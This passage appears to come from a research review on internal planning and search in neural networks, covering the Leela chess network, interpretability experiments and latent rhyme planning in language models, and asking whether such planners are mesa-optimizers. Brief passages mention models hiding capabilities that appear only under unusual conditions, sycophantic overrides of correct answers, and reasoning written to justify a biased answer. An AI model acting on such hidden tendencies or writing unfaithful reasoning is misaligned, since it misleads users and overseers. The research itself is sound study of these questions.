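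p.b. proposed a thought experiment to separate the two possibilities. Researchers train a network both to choose the best move and to predict whether a position leads to forced checkmate, but they remove one tactical pattern from the checkmate examples only. The network still learns the right moves for that pattern. If it looks ahead, it can follow those moves to the end and recognize the mate, whereas a network that has only learned patterns has nothing to connect this one with checkmate. Jenner expected a very narrow pattern to carry over even without look-ahead, especially if the two predictions shared most of their computation, so the experiment might not distinguish the two possibilities.

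### A test on composed problems

Leela's two existing outputs allow a rough version of the test. If Leela picks the first move of a mating combination because it has found the mate, its value output should show a high chance of winning, but if it picks the move because of a pattern, the value could be moderate or low. In September 2024, p.b. tried this on composed chess problems, which are invented puzzles that look unlike ordinary games.

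p.b. started with 193,704 problems from the German chess composition association Schwalbe, and had 54,424 left after removing those with invented rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish. In many of these, White is so far ahead that several moves win, and the challenge is to find the fastest mate, which Leela was never trained to do. The final test therefore used only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

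Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems. It solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, although people and search programs usually find longer mates harder. To explain this, p.b. suggested that short problems have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer moves in which to fit something clever.

Leela's value output, its predicted chance of winning, depended little on whether it solved the problem. It averaged about 40% in solved problems, whatever the length of the mate, and about 30% in unsolved ones. When White was far enough behind in material, the average for solved problems fell to zero, even though White had a forced win and Leela had picked its first move. From this, p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's strength, but acknowledged that the results also fit a network that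 relies mostly on patterns and occasionally looks ahead.

Jenner replied that the problems were probably so hard that Leela often found the first move by luck, because the move looked natural for other reasons. To avoid such cases, his own study had left out puzzles that a much weaker network could solve. He predicted that on p.b.'s problems the weak network would often give the right move a fair probability, that Leela would be less confident and often get later moves wrong, and that the look-ahead experiments would show smaller effects. Filtering with a weaker network had also occurred to p.b., who worried that critics would then say the test selected problems that transformers are bad at.

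Jenner and p.b. partly agreed. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of its weights to store knowledge and patterns. He objected mainly to the claim that the test had ruled out anything more. They disagreed about whether there is a turning point between patterns and search. A search algorithm needs much less stored knowledge, so p.b. expected a network that had really learned one to discard many of its patterns, as some small networks do on toy tasks. He doubted that Leela had. Jenner saw no such point on the range from a pure look-up table to brute-force search. He also couldn't think of an experiment for which the two would clearly predict different results.

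### What the test can measure

Later results make the test harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues ran a newer Leela network without search on mates from Lichess. It solved 99.6% of mates in one, 89.0% of mates in three and 70.7% of mates in five. The reverse trend in p.b.'s test therefore probably reflects how people compose problems more than how Leela solves them, although the two networks also differ. The drop on longer mates isn't good evidence of look-ahead either, because longer patterns are presumably rarer in training and harder to learn.

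The value output is also a less direct measure than it seems. Elias Sandmann and two colleagues examined it in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. Training teaches the value output to predict the result of games that Leela itself plays, so it should take into account the chance that Leela goes wrong. If π(m) is the probability Leela gives to move m, the value of a position should be roughly

V(position) = Σ π(m) · V(position after m)

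with the sum taken over all legal moves. Suppose Leela gives a winning move a probability of 45%, rates the position after it as a 90% win, and thinks every other move loses. The predicted chance of winning is then 0.45 × 0.9, or about 40%, even though the winning move may be its first choice.

This relation held fairly well on average for the hard puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues tested. A value of 40% in p.b.'s solved problems is therefore expected if Leela often picked the right move without much confidence, which is close to Jenner's explanation. It doesn't show that Leela looked ahead. On the solved puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues used for comparison, Leela's predicted chance of winning averaged 63.0%, but the selection favors puzzles where Leela is confident, so this figure would probably be higher however Leela found the moves.

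### Decoding a move at every layer

Sandmann and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens to a solution inside the network. They used the logit lens, which shows what the output would be if the network stopped early. Each of the network's 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, adds its results to the activations from the layers before. To decode layer 9, for example, they left out everything that later layers would add and fed the activations straight into the policy output. Leela also rescales its activations after each addition, so they kept the later rescaling steps. This gave them a probability for every legal move at the input and after each layer.

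The versions played each other to test whether the decoded moves meant anything. The rating was 351 at the input and 993 after layer 5, then rose only slightly, to 1,082 after layer 10. It jumped to 1,356 after layer 12 and 1,670 after layer 13, and the full network reached 2,268. The decoded moves therefore reflect real chess knowledge. But a poor move at an early layer doesn't prove that the network hasn't yet found a better one, since that layer might hold the information in a form the policy output can't use.

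Until about layer 12, the layers' move rankings are only weakly related to the final ranking, so the network doesn't gradually become more confident in one answer. In one puzzle that Leela solves with a knight sacrifice, the sacrifice is briefly the top-ranked move at layer 6. At layer 10 the top move is a check that loses the queen, and at layer 12 it is a rook move. The knight sacrifice ends up with a probability of 87.5%.

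### Solutions that disappear

Sometimes the correct move ranks first at an earlier layer and then falls behind another move. The researchers call these cases "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them from the Lichess database. They used much the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues but selected puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so that the network could finish the winning line if it found the first move.

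In one example, Black can force mate in two by sacrificing the queen on f1. The probability of that move changes as follows.

| Layer | Probability of the queen sacrifice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% |
| 5 | 66.5% |
| 11 | 60.3% |
| 12 | 88.3% |
| 13 | 30.6% |
| Output | 5.8% |

The output ranks a quiet queen move to c8 highest, but that move loses. The value output also misses the win in the original position, where it gives Black a 1.4% chance, but it gives Black 99.8% after the sacrifice. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value output likewise rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela ranks highest.

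The table also shows why ranking the correct move first in an early layer is weak evidence of look-ahead. The sacrifice already ranks first after the first layer, probably because it captures a piece and early layers often favor captures. Its rise at layer 12 is stronger evidence of look-ahead, because that layer contains the attention head that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square.

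### Is look-ahead still working?

To find out, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the original experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Leela still gives the correct first move some probability, so an intervention that disrupts look-ahead should reduce that probability further.

The results were similar to those for solved puzzles, though somewhat weaker. The destination of the third move was again unusually important in the middle and late layers. Setting the single attention weight between the two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In the queen sacrifice, this change reduced the move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. A probe found the third move's destination with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

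The researchers counted look-ahead as present in a puzzle if patching the third move's square did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares. By this measure, it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could use for patching, so a general failure of look-ahead is unlikely to explain the mistakes.

It is less clear how often look-ahead was responsible for the correct move. The researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still led after layer 13. Cutting the one attention weight removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other weights. Cutting a similar weight in layer 13 as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These are minimum estimates, because the information may have other routes to the first move's square. But in many of the remaining puzzles, heuristics alone may have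 put the correct move on top. So the evidence that Leela overrides a solution *found by look-ahead* is strong for a substantial minority of these puzzles and uncertain for the rest.

### A late shift toward safe moves

In 87.3% of the puzzles with forgotten moves, the solution involves a sacrifice, and most of the correct first moves are checks or captures. Leela replaces them with quiet moves 68.3% of the time. In 63.4% of cases, the correct move still ranks first just before the last step of layer 14, a feed-forward step that processes each square separately.

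Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers contain a learned preference for safe play. To measure this, they borrowed scores from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8, such as how safe a player's king is and how many threats the opponent has. If c is one of these scores and π(m) is the probability a layer gives to move m, the layer's preference is the average change it would produce:

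preference = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(now)]

For example, suppose a layer gives 80% probability to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 20% to one that worsens it by 30. Its preference for king safety is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2 points. In 10,000 positions from computer chess games, early and middle layers favored attacking the opponent's king and creating threats. Later layers put more weight on protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

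This fits the suspicion, but the two changes could coincide without one causing the other. The researchers therefore steered the network by adding a chosen direction to its activations to make it favor one kind of move. They calculated the direction from ordinary games, not puzzles. The best setting, applied after layer 13, made Leela give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. It recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that were not used to choose the setting.

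The same edit raised Leela's success rate on a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles from 88.6% to about 92.5%, with 519 newly solved and 129 newly failed. The edit was fairly large, half the average size of the activations, but edits in random directions helped much less, even when the researchers chose the best strength for each layer.

Some of the improvement could come simply from making Leela more aggressive. The solution to a puzzle is usually an aggressive move, so any edit that does this should help, whether or not Leela had already found the solution. With the edit, Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, which fits this explanation. Stockfish scores that better distinguished captures, checks and sacrifices from other moves also tended to work better for steering. But three of the four safety-related scores worked better than this tendency alone would predict.

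Steering at layer 2 gives better evidence of an override. It solved nearly as many puzzles as steering after layer 13. In the forgotten puzzles it recovered, the probability of the correct move stayed close to its usual values through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain came in the final layer. If steering had mainly helped Leela find new attacking moves, more of the gain should have come in earlier layers. The researchers still don't know how the final layer carries out the override. Steering the network while cutting its look-ahead connection would test how many of the recovered solutions depend on look-ahead.

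### What the training process would have rewarded

Leela might play these moves because its training rewarded them. The policy output learns to imitate a tree search, so if the search missed the sacrifice, the network would learn to miss it too.

Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the search on every forgotten puzzle with the settings from Leela's training. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, and that move received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. These positions probably never came up in training, but if they had, training would have pushed Leela toward the solution. Sacrifices usually lose in ordinary games, so a preference for safe moves would have been useful in training. That preference seems to carry over to unusual positions where it is wrong.

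The final layer is harmful only in this narrow sense. In 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, the move probabilities after layer 13 are closer to the training target than the final probabilities. But the final layer adds about 600 rating points in full games, and on solved puzzles it helps the engine's search. The full engine's search can correct the mistake by looking at the position after the sacrifice, where the value output is usually favorable to the player. This takes more computation than it would with the probabilities from layer 13.

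### A missed mate in one

Lin and colleagues traced a single mistake in more detail. They built simplified stand-ins for every attention and feed-forward step in the newer Leela network. Each stand-in represents what its step does as a combination of features from a set of 16,384, with only 30 active on any square. To trace a move, they turn off the active features one by one, keep those that most affect the move's probability, and then test how these affect one another. This produces an incomplete diagram of the computation behind the move, because the stand-ins only approximate the original steps.

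In the position described earlier, where White can mate at once by taking on h7 with the queen, the network gives that move a probability of only 28.8%. It gives 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% to a queen capture on d7. Part of the computation is sensible, since a bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7 and three features in different layers carry information from d3 to h7. Blocking this information in all three features lowered the probability of the mating move only to 23.35%, apparently because features in other layers do similar work.

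When Lin and colleagues removed a white pawn on g2, the network's probability of playing the mating move rose to 91.7%. It rose to 90.6% when they left the pawn in place but turned off the feature that detects it. The pawn protects White's queen on h3. The researchers suggest that the network gives too much weight to defensive considerations, and that it is less likely to play the immediate mate when the queen seems safe.

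There is good evidence that information about the pawn suppresses the mating move, but the reason is less certain. Turning off the pawn feature also weakened a later feature that relates to queen exchanges and depends on whether the queen is protected. When the researchers suppressed that later feature directly, the mating move gained only 3.62 percentage points, a small part of the total effect. The evidence also comes from a single position, and the network solves nearly every mate in one. As in the forgotten puzzles, safety considerations seem to outweigh a winning attack, but Lin and colleagues didn't show that the network first selected the mate and then rejected it.

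### Separate computations for separate moves

An override like this is easier to understand if the network works on several moves at once. Lin and colleagues compared the network's top two moves and found that they depend on mostly different features. In positions where the network clearly preferred one move, turning off a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, but later features for the other move by only 1.8%. In deeper layers, the important features concentrate on the squares where the move starts and ends.

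The network therefore seems to build support for each move largely separately. A late preference for safe moves could then change which move the network plays without disturbing the look-ahead that supports the rejected move, which is the pattern in the forgotten puzzles. This connection is only plausible, because the two studies used different networks.

### From the algorithm to the move

Leela does not play the winning move in a typical forgotten puzzle, though researchers who had only the patching, attention and probe results would probably predict that it does. To predict the move correctly, they would also need to know how much weight the network gives to look-ahead compared with everything else that affects its choice. The Sokoban agent's next action, by contrast, comes almost directly from its plan.

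Inferring the algorithm from the behavior is just as risky. When Leela misses a mate in two, the solution is often ranked first one layer before the output, and steering usually restores it, so the miss doesn't show that Leela can't look that far ahead. Sandmann and colleagues warn that a deployed model might also have capabilities that don't normally show in its behavior but appear under unusual conditions.

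Jenner told Filan that one motivation for the chess research was to develop general methods for detecting whether and where a model plans internally. Such methods could correctly find a plan that the model never carries out. Researchers could also see that a model doesn't act on a plan and wrongly conclude that it has none.

Leela's engine has a search that can correct the network's mistakes, but many models run without one. Sandmann and colleagues cite earlier findings in language models, where middle layers contained the right answer but false examples in the prompt, or a tendency to agree with the user, changed the output. They also suggest that training by reward might fail to remove such biases from models that reason in text, though they haven't tested this in a language model. The model learns from the chains of reasoning it produces, so if a bias keeps it from ever reaching the right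 answer, the training has nothing to reinforce.

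## Evidence from language models: words planned before they are written

A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token. It writes text by picking one token, adding it to the prompt and running again, a procedure that doesn't require it to represent any later word. But later words often constrain earlier ones. Someone who handles financial records is "an accountant", and a model can't reliably choose "an" over "a" unless it has in some sense already chosen "accountant". Training can also reward a model for computing something that becomes useful only ten words later, because the activations at one token remain available at every later token.

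There are also reasons to expect little planning. During ordinary training, a model always continues from the real text, not from its own predictions. If it fails to plan for "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an". Hanna and Ameisen suggest in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) that models may learn to plan only after exhausting simpler ways to improve their predictions. They also suggest that training by reward may create more pressure to plan, because a model then has to continue from its own words.

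### Decoding a later word

Koyena Pal and colleagues showed in *Future Lens* (2023) that the activations at a single token can contain information about several later tokens. They didn't call this planning, but some later researchers treated similar results as evidence of it. For example, some could decode the topic of a paragraph before the model wrote the paragraph. Hanna and Ameisen object that a later word can be predictable without any plan. For instance, if a model is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens.

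In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024), Wilson Wu and colleagues focused on representations that don't help predict the next token. This separates preparation from ordinary prediction, but it leaves out cases like "accountant", where anticipating the later word helps the model predict "an".

Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning by two effects of a model's internal representation of a later word. The representation must cause the model to write that word somewhere beyond the next token, which they call forward planning. It must also cause the model to write words that prepare for the later word, which they call backward planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", for example, a model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This is only forward planning, because the model would probably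 write "is" whatever the capital was.

Rhyming couplets are a popular test of planning because the first line fixes the sound of a word that comes much later. On ordinary text, Ma and Rui found that probes predicting the token eight places ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency. In couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average, yet a probe at the line break predicted it far better. The models evidently represent more about a distant word when the form of the text constrains it.

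### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence of latent planning comes from a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who examined the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model planned the rhyme in advance, rather than choosing each word to fit the text so far and finding a rhyme only at the end.

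The researchers found these features with a cross-layer transcoder, a simplified stand-in for the model's feed-forward steps, similar to those Lin and colleagues built for a chess network. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". Both "rabbit" and the comparison introduced by "like" were gone, so the planned word had affected the middle of the line as well as its end.

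They could also add features for a word that didn't rhyme, such as "green". Across 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. In a test that applied the edit at different tokens, it worked only at the line break.

Adding "green" shows that the model can write towards a word researchers supply, but not that it normally supplies one itself. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence that it does, because the model had activated the "rabbit" features on its own. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder missed some features. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) also note in *What's the plan?* that the evidence is a few persuasive examples from a closed model, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiments.

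### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in the open Qwen3 models, using sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion weights in their main experiments. They began with unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes the noun. All the models usually wrote "a" when it was correct, but only the largest reliably wrote "an" when it was needed. The two smallest always chose "a", the more common of the two.

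In some cases, the smaller models could work out the later word but didn't use it to choose the words before it. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", they could calculate that one dog remained but produced continuations like "are 1 dog".

Using transcoders, the researchers found features for "accountant" that were active before the article and that activated features for "an". Setting such planning features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying the planning features by five in examples the models had failed made them choose "an" much more often. This worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights too, so they seem to have an early version of the same mechanism. Multiplying random features didn't help. The edits hardly affected "a", presumably because a model can choose the common article by default.

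Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the feature for "accountant" directly raises the probability of "an" because the two words often occur together. They boosted the planning features while holding all other features fixed. This made the effect much weaker, so the planned word must affect the choice of "an" largely through the intermediate features. Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit. This is harder to rule out, but it less naturally explains "there is 1 dog left", where the models also planned.

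Maar and colleagues found a related effect in all 23 open models they tested, including some with only a billion weights. When they edited the activations at the question mark at the end of a question to change the noun in the model's answer, the article changed too. For example, a model steered from "eye" towards "heart" used "an" less and "a" more. But they calculated each edit from the average difference in activations between questions with one answer and questions with the other, so the edit could have carried information about the article as well as the noun. Hanna and Ameisen's test is more specific because they edited features for the noun and then traced the effect on the article.

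### Do open models prepare for a rhyme?

For couplets, Maar and colleagues used the same kind of edit. To change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", they calculated

edit = 1.5 × (average activations for "pain" lines − average activations for "sick" lines)

and added the result at a single token near the end of the first line. When they made the edit at the line's last word, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced a correct one. Only the weakest rhymers did substantially worse.

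This is weaker evidence of planning than it seems. The last word of the first line determines the rhyme, so changing the activations there is a little like changing the prompt. A model that used that word only when it reached the end of the second line would respond in the same way. Editing the activations at the line break is more informative, because a line break has no sound of its own. Such edits had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, two of Google's open models with 9 and 27 billion weights.

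To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues checked whether the earlier words in the second line make its rhyme more likely. In one example, the first line ends in "wing", and Gemma 2 9B normally continues "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "light", it writes "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what was left, such as "Soaring above bathed in a golden". All the models supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words must have made it more likely. Steered lines did about as well as ordinary ones.

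Hanna and Ameisen came to a more negative conclusion about couplets. They found features in Qwen3 models for the sounds in a rhyme, then suppressed those for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different one. The largest models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for correct rhymes without this steering. The wording of the second line also changed, but it didn't seem to lead up to the new rhyme. When the researchers removed the last word and had the steered model fill it in, the new rhyme was just as likely after the original wording as after the changed wording.

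Both teams tested Qwen3 and used similar definitions, so differences in models or definitions can't explain much of this conflict. But their tests measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the edit in place, so the model already had strong information about which rhyme to produce, and a small influence from the second line might not have been visible. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes even a small influence easier to detect. A single word such as "golden" before "light" could be enough to pass their test. The edits also differed. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, whereas the average difference used by Maar and colleagues includes everything that separates the two groups of lines.

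Both sets of results are consistent with a model that prepares for its rhyme only over the last few words. In Hanna and Ameisen's account, Qwen3 writes most of the second line with little planning. Near the end, features that mark the approaching line ending make the model attend back to the first line, which brings in the rhyme. In some couplets, the larger models also had features for a specific word, such as "night", shortly before they wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features in the middle of simple stories, the models sometimes wrote a suitable phrase around the word, such as "had a recurring dream". The larger models did this more often, but the results depended on how strongly the features were boosted.

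Maar and colleagues found something similar in Gemma 2 9B. In four examples, copying the activations of just two attention heads from a steered run into a normal one reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering's effect. The two heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually affect word choice only near the end of the second line.

### A rhyme that moves to the line break

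Ma and Rui compared the information probes can extract from models with the information the models use. They tested 14 Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the rhyme much better from the line break than from the first word of the next line. In Gemma 3, this advantage grew steadily with size, from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

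The researchers then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. In the other 13 models, it had little or no effect, even when they replaced the activations in every layer. Those models depended on the last word of the first line throughout. Attention may have carried information about that word's sound to the line break without any later computation using it.

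In Gemma 3 27B, the position that matters for the rhyme shifts from the last word to the line break partway through the network. Patching the last word works well in the early layers but stops working around layer 30, just as patching the line break begins to work. Ma and Rui traced this shift to a small group of attention heads that, at the line break, read from the last word. Replacing the output of one, two or three of these heads had almost no effect, but replacing five together produced the other rhyme 46% of the time.

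In a stricter test, the researchers traced the path of the information. They changed only the last word's activations and recorded how the five heads responded at the line break, then inserted those responses into an otherwise normal run. This produced the other rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% when they replaced everything at the line break.

These rates come from only five pairs of prompts, and the 63% rate has a confidence interval of 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui also ran a steering experiment with much more data, which gave the same pattern across the largest models. Maar and colleagues likewise found that edits at the line break worked in Gemma 3 27B but not clearly in the other models that both teams tested.

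The patching results show forward planning in Gemma 3 27B, but Ma and Rui didn't measure whether the model chose the words before the rhyme to lead up to it. Gemma's activations at the line break might represent only the rhyme's sound, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku's included features for particular words.

### Improvising in small models

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the line about the carrot to Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion weights. It continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They count a feature as part of a plan only if it promotes a later word and if suppressing it early removes that word, changes the next token, and changes at least one token between the two. No feature met all the conditions. Features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word, so the model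 seems to have improvised the rhyme.

The same model did appear to plan when it wrote computer programs. One task was to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. The model first sorted the list by writing the list's name, `digits`, and then the command `sort`. A feature for `sort` was active before the model wrote `digits`. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model began with `max_num` instead, never sorted the list, and failed the task.

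The researchers could classify 24 of the 60 programming tasks that the model solved, and found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. Some of the planning is doubtful. In another task, they traced a plan for the number 2 in a formula back to a first-layer feature at the word "find" in the instructions. A language model's activations at a word depend only on the text up to that word, so this feature may be too early to reflect a plan for that particular formula. The test also shows only that suppressing a feature changes the words in between, not that the model chose those words to reach the later one.

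*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) studied rhymes in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. "Prolepsis" is Jacopin's term for an early decision that later layers maintain and don't correct. In one experiment, Gemma had to supply the last word of a four-line poem. Jacopin suppressed features for words like "about" and added one for "around" at each token of the prompt in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.000005% except when the change was made at the final token, which raised it to 45.7%.

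The sharp peak is at the final token, immediately before the rhyme, so an edit there shows how the model chooses its next word but does not show that it planned the word earlier. The first version of the paper presented the peak as a replication of the Claude 3.5 Haiku result, which it resembles. Jacopin corrected this in July 2026, after further experiments in which edits at the line break had no effect in either model. The corrected result agrees with Nainani and colleagues' finding that Gemma 2 2B improvises its rhymes.

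Jacopin also suggests that a network needs more than 16 layers to commit to a rhyme, but now calls this a hypothesis. The evidence is weak. Gemma rhymed two of ten couplets normally and none when Jacopin skipped its last four layers. Even if skipping them made no difference and the true rate were 20%, Gemma would rhyme none of ten couplets about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

Jacopin tried six simpler methods, including patching and average-difference edits, and none redirected Gemma's rhymes. Maar and colleagues succeeded with average-difference edits in other models, probably in part because they edited the end of the first line and accepted any word with the new rhyme, whereas Jacopin was trying to produce a particular word.

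| Study | Models | Where edits changed the rhyme | Did earlier words prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Yes, in the examples shown |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, up to 14 billion weights | End of the first line | Little, except in short phrases |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | Last word in all, line break clearly in two sizes of Gemma | Yes, more than chance |
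| Ma and Rui | 14 open models | Last word in most, line break in Gemma 3 27B | Not measured |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Just before the rhyme | No |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Just before the rhyme | No sign of it |

Much of the disagreement over whether language models plan their rhymes is therefore about what counts as planning. Nearly all of these models plan if sensitivity to the first line's last word is enough, but only Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Gemma clearly do if the model must store the rhyme at the line break and use it from there. Size matters but doesn't fully explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 70B doesn't use the line break and Gemma 2 9B does. Nobody has yet identified what in the models' design or training causes it.

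### Planning a word and comparing candidates

A model that plans to end a line with "rabbit" and writes towards it is looking ahead, but it is only searching if it also weighs other endings. Claude 3.5 Haiku does some of this, because "rabbit" and "habit" were active together and suppressing one led to the other. But the researchers didn't find two complete lines in the model's activations, or anything that evaluated them, so the model may have chosen "rabbit" only because it goes well with "carrot". The Sokoban agent's memory, by contrast, holds whole routes that compete.

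Nainani and colleagues found a similar case in the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions. The task was to calculate the nth tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers, which is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The model had features for the "2" in this formula and for a minus sign that appears in a wrong one, and it wrote the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct one. The instruction-trained version had only the correct plan. Two continuations evidently competed in the base model, but they could have been associations of different strength, with no evaluation of either formula.

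Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for alternatives more systematically, in small transformers that they trained to find paths through graphs. Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy that shared no nodes with them. After the network chose one correct path, the researchers measured whether its earlier activations held more information about the other correct path than about the decoy. They compressed the activations and the paths into short codes and calculated the mutual information between them:

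I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is how often codes a and b occur together, and the sum covers all pairs of codes. The result is zero if knowing one code gives no information about the other.

In networks trained on ordinary next-token prediction, the activations held 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy when paths were four nodes long. With six nodes, the ratio fell to 1.45, and the share of problems solved fell from 92% to 60%. These networks don't seem to discard every alternative before they start to write. But they might only have computed which nodes connect the start to the goal, as other transformers trained on graph search do, without ranking the paths. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues made no edits, so we don't know whether the information about the unused path affects the choice.

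An informal experiment tested comparison more directly, using behavior alone. It gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, two older OpenAI models, a list of options such as these:

- A: (2, [3, 2, 1])
- B: (0, [2, 1, 3])
- C: (1, [2, 3, 1])

The first number in each option is a position in the list that follows, counting from zero. The model had to find the digit at that position in each list and choose the option where that digit was largest. Here the digits are 1, 2 and 3, so the answer is C. The task is a very small search because it involves calculating a value for each option and then comparing the values.

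Both models did best when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer with a single letter, GPT-4-turbo had some success if the instructions came before the options, but GPT-3.5-turbo didn't. Neither succeeded if the instructions came afterwards. One explanation is that a model that already has the instructions can evaluate each option as it reads it. Otherwise, it would have to evaluate them all within the last few tokens, where it has less chance to reuse its weights.

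However, the failure may have little to do with comparison, because GPT-4-turbo did nearly as badly at calculating the value of a single option when the instructions came last. Both models are also far weaker than current ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a recent model can compare in one forward pass.

### Search on the page

Written reasoning removes much of this difficulty, because a model can evaluate one candidate at a time and read the results back when choosing among them. The search then takes place across the text and the forward passes together, even if no single pass contains a search. A model that solves a hard problem this way may be searching in the ordinary sense, but its success isn't evidence of a search within its activations.

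Reasoning that looks like a search does not always determine the answer. Maar and colleagues cite research in which models, biased by a prompt towards a wrong answer, often wrote explanations that justified it. They interpret this as latent planning over a much longer span of text, in which the model represents the answer first and then writes reasoning that leads up to it. If so, the alternatives the model writes out may not have affected its choice.

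## Do the planners found so far meet the definition of a mesa-optimizer?

A mesa-optimizer searches through options and chooses among them using an explicitly represented objective. The Sokoban agent, the chess network Leela and the language models that plan rhymes all use information about future actions, but not all of them meet this definition.

| Network | Several options | A search among them | An explicit objective |
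|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent | Yes, competing routes for a box | Yes | Disputed |
| Leela, without its tree search | Yes, at least two first moves in some close positions | Probably, but shallow | None found |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, writing couplets | Sometimes, two possible rhymes | Not shown | None found |

### Options and search

The Sokoban agent is the clearest case of search. Taufeeque and colleagues list four components that any search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a transition model that predicts the results of actions, a rule for choosing what to explore next, and a value function for choosing the final plan. The agent's memory maps the board, its kernels encode what a push does, and it extends routes straight ahead before trying turns, so only the value function is seriously in doubt.

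The researchers also found path channels and plan extension kernels in four more agents trained from different random starting weights. Most of these agents also had the connections that make routes compete. In the main agent, those connections formed early, within the first 19 million of two billion training steps.

Leela gives every legal move a score, and in Cruz's experiments the scores of two first moves seemed to depend on what each led to. In a post about the original study by Jenner and colleagues, Jenner wrote that he strongly suspected Leela sometimes compares lines of play. But he also described how the network might look ahead without searching, by examining one promising line and, if it fails, falling back on a move that looks safe. Cruz found that one attention head carries information along the lines that follow both first moves, which is evidence that Leela does not work this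 way in close positions.

Leela's value output scores positions, but the network doesn't reliably choose the move that leads to the best-scored position, which is a reason to doubt that this output is the missing objective. In the "forgotten puzzles", where Leela plays the wrong move, the value output nearly always rates the position after the right move as better. Researchers compare these positions by running the network again on each one, which the network can't do within a single forward pass.

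The language models have the weakest case, because researchers found nothing in Claude 3.5 Haiku that evaluated its two possible rhymes.

### The claim for the Sokoban agent

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their agent settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers, which pursue a goal through actions, exist. In their slides for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, they were slightly more cautious, writing that the network has "sort of a value function", but they still called it a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

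In a planning program, a value function scores each state or plan by how good it is, and the program uses these scores to choose. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that activations in the path channels do the same job. Obstacles weaken the activations along a route all the way back to its start, so the activation at a box's square reflects how promising the route from there is. That activation also helps determine which route the agent takes.

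The network has an ordinary value output too, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The researchers think this output probably just counts the active squares in the path channels, which would roughly indicate how many steps remain.

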